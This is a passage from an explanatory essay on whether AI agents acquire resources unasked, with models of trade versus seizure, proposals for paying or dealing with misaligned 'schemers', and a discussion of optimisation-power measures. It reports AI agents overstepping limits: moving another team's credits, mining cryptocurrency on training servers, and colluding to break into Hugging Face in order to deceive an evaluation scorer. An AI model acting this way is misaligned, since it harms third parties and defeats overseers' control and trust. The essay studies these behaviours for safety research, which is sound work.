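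A short deadline gives a maximiser a firmer reason to stop. The theorem prover gains nothing from extra machines if acquiring them takes more work than they can do before the deadline. A deadline also ends the checking, provided that the goal concerns only what exists at a certain moment. For example, if the goal is only to have 32 paperclips at noon on Friday, checking them on Saturday cannot improve the score.

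Still, a deadline rules out only investments whose returns would come too late. An agent with one hour left can benefit from renting a thousand machines if they are available within a minute. Faster agents will generally find more investments that yield returns in time, so a deadline may restrain a strong agent much less than a weak one.

Limiting an agent to a single task doesn't guarantee that it will stop acquiring resources either. Booking a table and proving the Riemann hypothesis are both single tasks that end once the agent succeeds, but it could use any amount of computing before it finds a proof. A task limits acquisition only if the agent can finish it with modest resources and doesn't care much about removing the last small doubt that it succeeded.

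### Trade and seizure

Other agents can be suppliers as well as threats. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two arguments that this will make powerful AI systems behave well. Hall suggested in 2007 that such systems would act ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less than the other party to produce it, so both can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical.

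They are right that an agent with almost any goal can benefit from trade. The reply from Benson-Tilsen and Soares is that it will trade only while trade yields more than force. To make this concrete, let T be the value of trade to the agent. Let S be the value of seizing everything, p the probability that seizure succeeds, and c the cost of the fight. An agent that cares only about the result trades while

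T > p × S − c

If T is 30, S is 100 and c is 20, the agent trades as long as its chance of winning is below one half. If that chance later rises to 90% and c falls to 5, seizure is worth 85 and the agent stops trading. Its goal hasn't changed, and its years of honest dealing were no evidence that it would keep trading. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people only while cooperation produces more digits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's view is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

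The value of trade can also fall. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as people and an AI bargaining over one unit of resources. People supply labour and infrastructure, without which the AI would produce only a fraction θ of its full output per unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore give up at most a share of 1 − θ to keep them working.

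Suppose that people need a tenth of the world's resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is also enough to sustain their work. If the AI would be 80 per cent as productive without people as with them, it will concede up to a fifth of the resources, so a deal can benefit both sides. If it would be 95 per cent as productive, it will concede at most a twentieth, which is too little to restore people to their former position. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this result, because it scales the AI's output by the same factor with or without people. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to offer, but it may be worth less than a tenth of the world's resources.

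Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI. Suppliers who compete do worse still, since the AI can buy from whoever asks for the least. Mohseni compares the weaker party to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

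People can also gain leverage by being able to reduce the AI's output in a conflict. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its potential output, the most it will concede rises to 1 − θ + γ. People could impose this loss through courts or by force, but a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as the AI produces more. Mohseni also considers laws that would still bind the AI after people had lost all their leverage. Someone would have to enforce these laws, and the outcome would then depend on the enforcer's values, or on a constraint inside the AI itself.

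As in the Bit Universe, abundant resources elsewhere protect people only if the AI runs out of uses for more. An AI with an insatiable goal may not need a war to get what people have, because it could outbid them for land and energy.

Whether a goal is satiable also affects how much an AI must care about people to leave them resources. In the model, the AI gives a weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output. Once it no longer needs people, leaving them a tenth of the resources is a pure loss by its original goal. By Mohseni's formula, in the model's units, the AI will leave them that tenth only if α is at least 0.61 when it can make 10 units of output from all the resources, and at least 0.99 when it can make 1,000. The exact figures depend on the choice of units, but the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows. If the goal is satiable, however, extra output eventually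 matters little to the AI, so a smaller weight is enough.

However, competition may select against agents that stop acquiring resources. An agent that stops at 400 units will end up with less than an equally skilled rival that keeps acquiring more. Mohseni examines a population in which some AIs leave people a share of their resources, others keep everything, and AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. If the generous AIs leave a fifth, the selfish ones can spread unless monitors take at least a fifth of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources take only 15 per cent on average, which is too little. This result assumes that a type of AI spreads because it holds more resources. Developers and customers might instead choose AIs that are safe and pleasant to deal with, which would count as a sanction on the others.

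### Paying an agent not to seize more

If agents stop trading when they could gain more by force, one remedy is to build agents that don't value a huge gain much more than a small one. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the last. This is meant as protection in case the systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

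Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and would otherwise get nothing. If its utility is proportional to its resources, people must offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought compares this with an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Let q be the probability the AI gives to receiving the promised payment x, and p its chance of a successful takeover. Since a whole universe is worth practically 1 to this AI, it cooperates if

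q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p

With α = 0.01, a 51 per cent chance of payment and a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would succeed, the AI would need an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day as a permanent wage. If it were 90 per cent sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. Under the stopping rule above, with growth of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same AI would stop accumulating at about $266. With a 51 per cent chance of payment, an AI whose α is 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.9 million, which is still a tiny price for avoiding a takeover attempt.

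These payments rely on instrumental convergence, so people can make an offer without knowing the AI's final goal. The AI still has reason to acquire resources, but earning them is its best way to do so.

By the same inequality, no payment is enough if p is at least as large as q, so the proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain of victory. Forethought accepts this and concentrates on earlier, less confident systems, which might help to make their successors safe. It also warns against too much risk aversion. An AI that cares almost entirely about its first few dollars would rather take a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 than wait for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

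A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* also objected that such systems might accept payment now and leave the takeover to later AIs. The deal would then prevent one attempt without making the future much safer. This seems a serious worry unless the payments also secure something lasting, such as useful safety research or evidence of the AI's real goals.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that people could sometimes make deals even with an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources. A schemer is a misaligned AI that behaves well for strategic reasons. An early schemer may have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and its developers will probably replace it soon. It could help its successor take over, but the successor may not share its goals.

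In an invented example, such an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking everything and puts the chance that people will keep their word at 50 per cent. It then does better by accepting any offer above 2 per cent of the future's resources than by rebelling. If the AI's help would reduce the risk of a later takeover from 30 per cent to 20, people would still benefit after giving up that much. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case was even stronger for AIs with bounded or diminishing utility, since they would accept a far smaller fraction of the future.

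Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle to deals with AIs. An AI cannot easily sue a company that breaks a promise, and it may forget the negotiation while the company keeps whatever it learned. One suggestion is a foundation that would hold money on the AI's behalf, with trustees bound to represent its interests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would avoid much of the problem. The AI's own promises are also hard to trust, especially if it expects to become stronger. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to alter its goals could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change, but nobody can yet verify an AI's goals reliably enough for this.

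A deal also requires the AI to want something fairly consistently. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that dealmaking assumes one party wants something and the other knows what it is. It isn't clear that current systems meet this condition, since a language model that asks for a donation in one conversation may ask for something quite different in the next.

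Researchers have started to measure current models' attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports risk premiums, which are roughly the share of a gamble's average payout that a model would give up to receive a certain amount instead. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to about 15 per cent at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

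These premiums are small by the standards of Forethought's proposal. Instead of a coin toss for $10 million or nothing, the less risk-averse of Forethought's two example AIs would accept a guaranteed payment of about $693,000, giving up 86 per cent of the average payout. The benchmark's gambles may have a different form, but a premium of 15 or 24 per cent suggests that today's models would need much larger payments than Forethought has in mind, if they would choose the same way given a real opportunity.

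Training can change these attitudes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models towards a described character made them more risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The experiments used Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the amount of training text mattered most. They don't establish whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to rely on when offering a model rewards for cooperating. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. But the high stakes in such tests are hypothetical, because giving a model a real chance to take over the world would be unsafe.

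## Whether current AI agents acquire resources without being asked

Most current AI agents are language models connected to tools, so that a model can run commands on a computer and see the results. We can't infer how these systems behave from theorems about ideal agents, so researchers have begun to test whether the agents take resources without being asked. AI developers have also reported a few cases that arose by accident.

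A case of unrequested acquisition should meet three conditions. The agent obtained something of general use, such as money or computing time, it was not told to do so, and the evidence suggests that it did so as a means to something else, not by mistake or from habit. An agent that earns money in a simulated business fails the second condition if making money is its assigned task.

The first condition excludes some alarming behaviour, such as stealing answer keys or passwords. An answer key helps with only one test. A password may give access to many systems, but like know-how, it fails the opportunity-cost test for a resource. Passwords and secret files increase an agent's power and may lead it to resources, as when a password opens an account with computing time, but until then the agent has gained only access or information.

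### Ability, inclination and the wording of the prompt

An agent that can acquire resources may not be inclined to. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself, including obtaining resources. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites it as part of the evidence that leading models can acquire resources and set up computing when a prompt or the surrounding software directs them to. Success on such a test is evidence that a model can do this, but doesn't show whether it would when it had an ordinary alternative and instructions to the contrary.

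InstrumentalEval came closer to measuring inclination. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced it to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class it as a mixture of the two kinds of test. They also complain that such tests often cover only one family of behaviour or put the model under special pressure.

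The prompt can greatly affect how often models scheme. *SchemeArena* (2026) gave four older models an explicit long-term goal, and they schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases. Adding pressure made little further difference. Scheming is broader than resource acquisition, but the result fits the idea that instrumental behaviour comes from having a goal. A model might also treat a strongly worded goal as a hint about what the tester wants to see.

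Elstner, summarising work with Mia Hopman and others from March 2026, reports much lower figures for realistic settings. The four settings gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals by scheming. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3 per cent in one setting. Prompt passages that the researchers wrote to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, while passages taken from the prompts of real products rarely did. A high rate under a specially written prompt is therefore weak evidence of what agents do unasked.

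### A test with little to gain

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. Each run consisted of ten maintenance tasks, such as setting up a remote login service or finding the process using the most processor time. An agent had up to 25 turns per task. Each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

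The researchers looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition, and counted only behaviour that went beyond what the task required. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, reviewed the records and flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

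Resource acquisition on its own averaged 0.87 per cent before any correction. GPT-5 mini had the highest score, 3.7 per cent, from a judge that looked only for this behaviour. But a judge that considered all five kinds found power-seeking of *any* kind in 0.8 per cent of the same model's tasks. The two judges evidently applied different standards, so the rates for the smaller categories are not very reliable.

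Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the 40 confirmed cases, but its figure is doubtful for another reason. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it often began the next without waiting for instructions, guessing what they would be. Azarm and colleagues think many of these cases were hallucination or incompetence. Those cases would fail the third condition, because an agent that misunderstands its job isn't using the extra access as a means to anything.

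To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and go beyond its assigned tasks. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but they scored only 9.3 per cent on the scale used for the other models. This may be because a run of ten tasks counted as flagged if any one task was flagged. If so, the check shows that the judge detects runs containing power-seeking, but not that it detects every instance.

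The low rates are still good evidence that these models don't take resources at every opportunity, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they had more to gain. Agents could complete every task honestly, and each run ended after ten tasks, which left little time to benefit from anything they accumulated. Even a ruthless maximiser might therefore have left the extra resources alone. Azarm and colleagues similarly suggest that the tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear.

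In two of the conditions, the researchers tried to give the agent a motive by warning that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. With this threat alone, the judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks, compared with 2 per cent with no threat. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by going back to fix earlier failures, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason. The judge counted this as self-preservation, although the agent was doing extra work rather than acquiring resources.

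Difficulty was more closely related to misbehaviour. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a power-seeking rate of 8.7 per cent, against 1 per cent for those that took five or fewer. Some of this difference may reflect Gemini's hallucinations. Persistence may also matter. Grok 4 Fast, the model with no confirmed cases, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, so it had less opportunity to misbehave than a model that kept trying.

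### What happens when the honest route fails

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues deliberately varied the obstacles in a sandbox test of ten models. Each of the seven office-like tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. Two concern resources directly. In one, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of credits, and can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, it has to submit a job to a cluster of graphics processors before a deadline, and can use a higher-priority account that isn't assigned to it. The other five tasks mostly involve shutdown controls, maintenance rules and similar boundaries.

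The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 samples. They scored the agents by what had changed on the computer, not by what the agents wrote. Agents took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17 per cent of their samples and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases.

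The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate. The table gives the rates for six of the eight versions, calculated from the published differences.

| Version of the task | Samples with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Rule about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
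| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 17.6% |

Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the honest route raised the rate ninefold. The two versions that permit the shortcut provide the best evidence about motive. Their rules are the same, but the agents almost stop taking the shortcut when it no longer helps, as one would expect if they were choosing it as a means to an end. However, the figures cover all seven tasks, not just the two about resources.

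The researchers had three language models review the written records of the 86 cases, and the review supported a deliberate, task-directed shortcut in 83. In 78 of these, the agent had connected the shortcut to its task in its own words, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. No human has checked these classifications, and what an agent writes may not be what caused its action. The scoring program also wrongly marked two Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs as violations when the agent had declined to tamper with anything.

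In one pair of records from the budget task, the official steps left both agents 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. The transfer meets all three conditions because credits are a general resource, nobody had asked for it, and the agent explained what it was for. But GLM-5.1 took only the 500 credits it lacked, so the case is evidence that an agent will sometimes break a rule to get what a task requires, not that it will accumulate resources in case they prove useful.

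The processor task produced few such cases. The budget task and two tasks about maintenance and shutdown account for 73 of the 86, so at most 11 of the 240 samples from the processor task can have involved the wrong account. Evidently, most of these models did not take a resource merely because they had the opportunity.

Simple measures also reduced the behaviour. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three worst tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the honest route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the agents to report obstacles, spelled out the rule in the prompt, or let a report of the obstacle count as finishing the job. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where a single command would still solve the problem.

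The agents may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. The researchers found clear signs of this in only 11 of the 1,680 records, and in ten of those the agent did not take the shortcut. They could not detect suspicions that the agents never wrote down.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Outside planned tests, the clearest report of an agent taking a general resource comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on a model called ROME. ROME's developers were using reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and when the developers compared the times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

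According to the paper, the agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. No prompt mentioned either activity, and the tasks required neither. The developers describe them as "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

The mining easily meets the first two conditions, since the agent was turning processor time into money without permission. The word "instrumental" suggests that it also meets the third, but the account of the incident contains none of the agent's reasoning, and no information about who would have received the coins or whether the agent ever tried to spend any.

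The incident is good evidence that training can produce unrequested resource acquisition, but it leaves the reason unclear. The agent's tasks were exercises that ended when its code passed or failed tests, and cryptocurrency doesn't help code pass a test. Mining would have been useful only for some goal beyond the exercise, and the paper offers no evidence that the agent had one. The agent may have been reproducing something common in the text it learned from, since mining on other people's servers is a familiar crime. Or it may have run a program without understanding what the program did.

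### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents' reasoning is much better documented in an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

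Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a misunderstanding. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, which would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never set up.

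So the agents looked for a way to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, and they hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, in order to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

METR had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per agent. The labels were getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents), getting solutions or records of other attempts (89), getting shared infrastructure or credentials (66), exploring opportunistically (44) and helping the other agents (21). Understanding or reaching the scorer was labelled the main motive for around 60 agents.

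By the three conditions, the attack on Hugging Face was mostly a search for information and access. Nobody asked the agents to carry it out, and they clearly treated it as a means to an end, but what they were mainly looking for would have helped them only with ExploitGym.

The agents did acquire a general resource. Two days before the main attack, some of them gained use of a computer that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal. It gave them processing power and easier access to the internet, and they used it for research and later as a base for the attack. This acquisition meets all three conditions. The agents also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems, but these gave them access and don't yet count as a resource. METR is not sure they ever used the credentials.

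Some of the agents' reasoning resembles Omohundro's argument more closely than anything in the controlled tests does. METR found that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful for the group. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that general capabilities could be useful to its community of peers. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits because it was 500 short, whereas these agents were gathering resources before they knew how they would use them.

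Other behaviour fits the standard picture less well. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help others. A few of these reasoned that they had little left to lose, but an agent that simply maximised its own score would have given away less. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the sharing. A few agents also showed restraint. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen credentials.

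The 700 cases are not independent, because the agents read the same messages and often took assignments from each other. A few agents' early decisions may have drawn in the others. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

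METR also acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and they had no time to check the motive labels in detail. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The finding that the agents focused heavily on the scorer is probably correct, since many quoted passages support it, but the exact proportions could easily be wrong.

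### Telling the explanations apart

An agent might take a resource because it has worked out that the resource would help, because training rewarded similar behaviour, because it is imitating text about hackers or ambitious machines, or because it has made a mistake. These explanations can overlap, as when training teaches an agent to reason about means and ends, but they predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

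Error is the easiest explanation to test, because it should become rarer when the instructions are clearer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite widely discussed experiments in which models resisted shutdown. A later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of that behaviour. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' own tests, a vague rule raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9 to 6.7 per cent, so confusion about what was allowed probably explains some of the shortcuts. It can't explain the agents that acknowledged a rule and then broke it, or those that attacked Hugging Face after remarking that it was out of scope.

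Making a resource useless can help show whether an agent takes it because of reasoning or habit. An agent acting from habit should keep taking it, like the agent described earlier that kept collecting keys after it had more than it needed. The models in *Instrumental Choices* mostly stopped, which is evidence for reasoning. The test isn't conclusive, because training could also produce a habit that is triggered only when a shortcut looks useful.

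The ExploitGym agents ignored an easy route to full marks and spent days on a hard one because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. A habit of doing whatever had earned reward before might have led them to submit the flags instead. Their plans followed from their false beliefs, which is strong evidence of means-end reasoning about the scorer. But training may still have given them the inclination to cheat, and to do it in groups. METR repeats OpenAI's statement that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May.

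Researchers could investigate that possibility by giving the same tasks to copies of the model saved before and after the relevant training. METR could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use and had left its training outside the scope of the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. A simpler check for ROME would be to compare the rewards for episodes with and without mining. If the episodes with mining received higher rewards, training could have reinforced it directly. Otherwise, the mining was more likely to be imitation, error or a side effect of something else that training had encouraged.

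If agents acquire resources because they are imitating stories about rogue machines, they should do it more in situations that resemble those stories. Researchers could test this by replacing money and processors with an invented resource that has the same uses but appears in no such story. Imitation would be the better explanation if agents took the familiar resource and left the invented one, while reasoning would be the better explanation if they took both, and only when it helped.

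Even a clear case of means-end reasoning in one task would not confirm instrumental convergence, because it involves only one goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. A direct test would give the same model many unrelated goals, make the same spare machine available each time, and vary whether using it helped. It would also have to run long enough for an agent to benefit from taking more than it immediately needed.

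## Measuring optimisation power in bits

An agent that takes a resource may use it badly, so counting what agents take doesn't tell us how much they can achieve. To measure that, we need a scale that works for agents with different goals. Yudkowsky's scale expresses a result's rarity in bits, and he explained how to calculate it in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*.

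### From a ranking to a score

The calculation needs the agent's own ranking of the possible outcomes. It also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or acted at random. It then has three steps:

1. Find where the outcome x that the agent achieved stands in the ranking.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of x and of every outcome the agent ranks equal to it or higher.
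3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose an agent gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one it got, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit means that results at least this good are half as common. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

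Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw probabilities are so small. He notes that it would take far more than a trillion random rearrangements of the letters in a book to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add scores from unrelated tasks. Getting the best of eight outcomes on each of two separate puzzles has a 1 in 64 chance of happening at random, so it is worth 6 bits. But a machine that solves a hundred such puzzles scores 300 bits without being any better at puzzles, so we can compare two scores only if they cover the same amount of work.

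We also have to know what the agent wants before we see the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of 1 in 2³⁰, so we could award 30 bits to an imaginary mind that wanted exactly the sequence we got. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that positing a mind shorten our description of events. It doesn't here, because specifying what the mind wanted takes 30 bits. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the search for a formal definition, gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a tiny part of the space the water could otherwise reach. The cap would score highly if we assumed it wanted the water to stay there, yet few people would call it an optimiser. The bit score is therefore more useful for measuring a known agent than for identifying one.

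### Actions with uncertain results

When an action could lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, scores it by its expected bits, calculated like expected utility. For example, if the best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits and the fourth best scores 1, an action with an equal chance of each scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain.

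Under this rule, an agent that does nothing still scores above zero. With eight equally likely outcomes, its average is about 1.1 bits. An agent that always brings about the worst outcome scores 0, the lowest possible score. So to measure an agent's contribution, we should compare its score with an idle agent's, not with zero.

If we know the agent's utility function, Yudkowsky suggests judging its plan instead of the outcome, by finding what fraction of all possible plans have at least as much expected utility. A plan that only one in a thousand could match scores about 10 bits, even if bad luck ruins it. The difficulty, as he points out in *Optimization*, is that the observer has to supply the probabilities. If the agent understands the world better than the observer, its best plans may look mediocre. The observer could eventually notice this, because the agent would keep getting better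 results than the observer expected.

### One outcome, two baselines

The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes an example of a robot that tidies a room. If we assign equal probability to the room being tidy or untidy, a tidy room counts as 1 bit of optimisation. If we instead use the probabilities of what would happen without the robot, and give the room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, the same result counts as 11 bits.

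Yudkowsky's simplest version of the measure counts states, so the score depends on how we describe them. If we list 2,047 ways for the room to be untidy and one way for it to be tidy, counting gives 11 bits too. Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same difficulty for counting end states. A commenter on the 2023 post gave the example of someone who ranks "the laws of physics hold" first and then lists a vast number of ways of breaking them. Counting gives that person an enormous score for doing nothing. Using what would have happened anyway as the baseline gives a more sensible score of 0 bits.

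In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that people often take their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. They give little credit for a solution they find obvious because it seems likely to turn up anyway, although a chimpanzee might never find it. In 2008, he gave this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

If two agents share the same preferences, changing the baseline can reverse the order of their scores unless we know for certain which outcome each will achieve. Suppose that, of three possible outcomes, action A brings about the second best for certain, and action B gives equal chances of the best and the worst. If the baseline makes all three equally likely, A scores 0.58 bits and B scores 0.79 on average. If the baseline gives the best outcome a probability of 40 per cent, the second best 10 per cent and the worst 50 per cent, A scores 1 bit and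 B averages only 0.66. Two observers using different baselines could therefore agree about what the agent wants and what each action does, but disagree about which action shows more optimisation power.

### The world or the observer?

These examples raise the question of whether the score describes the agent's effect on the world or the observer's expectations. Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, suspected the latter. If optimisation is a kind of surprise, he argued, someone who understands an agent's workings should find its results less optimised than a stranger does, and a programmer who knows where the agent will end up should see no optimisation at all.

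The defenders replied that the baseline describes the world without the agent. Knowing that the robot will tidy the room doesn't change what we think would happen in its absence, so the score stays at 11 bits. The score would rise if we became more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy. This answers Baker's original point, but another commenter was still uneasy because only one course of events happens, and the room without the robot is only imagined. The reply was that we can run an experiment in which we set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in once, and compare the results.

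An experiment helps, because observers with different expectations could agree on what they counted, but the experimenter still has to make choices. If the rooms are exactly alike, the one without a robot will presumably stay untidy every time, which makes the baseline probability 0 and the robot's score infinite. To get a figure like 1 in 2,048, the experimenter has to choose something to vary between trials, such as the day of the week or whether guests arrive. The experimenter also has to decide what "without the robot" covers, because an owner with no robot might hire a cleaner. Once these choices are made, the score seems to be a fact about the world, much as a car's speed is a fact once we have said what the car is moving relative to.

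One participant in the discussion hoped to avoid baselines by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of a state. A system would count as objectively optimised if this length fell, as it does when water freezes into an ice cube. The participant was still working out the mathematics. As described, the idea also leaves out what the agent wants, which may well be something complicated, such as a finished novel in place of blank pages.

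The measure is connected to physics through the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that will either save or destroy the world. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, so we must release at least that much entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The exchange is worthwhile because nobody cares about the photon, whereas an agent that cared equally about every physical detail could never gain from it.

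Yudkowsky also claims that a highly optimised result is strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter compared this to a common mistake in statistics. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result worth 10. Chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries, but the result is still evidence *against* an optimiser, which would have done far better. To weigh the evidence, we need the probability of the actual result with an optimiser and without one, and the bit score gives us neither. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects more generally that Yudkowsky only applies ordinary Bayesian inference to a vague idea, and that this doesn't help us judge the pace of AI development.

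### Armstrong's objection: rare is not the same as good

Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Bits measure how hard it would be to find a solution by chance, but not how good the solution is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong didn't think we would have much to fear from such an AI.

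Commenters answered that this comes from the problem rather than from a fault in the measure. Suppose that solutions have values between 0 and 1, and that half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, so an agent that achieves another hundred bits has searched extremely well but can gain at most 0.01 in value.

This is a good defence of bits as a measure of search, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's practical point. Anyone who wants to know how much difference an agent will make also needs to know how quickly value rises as solutions become rarer, and they can't get that from a ranking. One commenter compared an investor who wants to maximise dollars with one who wants to maximise the logarithm of dollars. They rank all certain outcomes identically, so they get the same score for the same fortune. Yet doubling $1 million is worth a thousand times as much to the first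 investor as doubling $1,000, while the second values both equally.

### Subtraction and a hard logic problem

Another comment on Armstrong's post compares two tasks. In the first, the agent receives numbers x and z and has to find a y such that x + y = z. In the second, it receives a logical expression and has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that the whole expression is true. The second task is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and no known method solves every case quickly.

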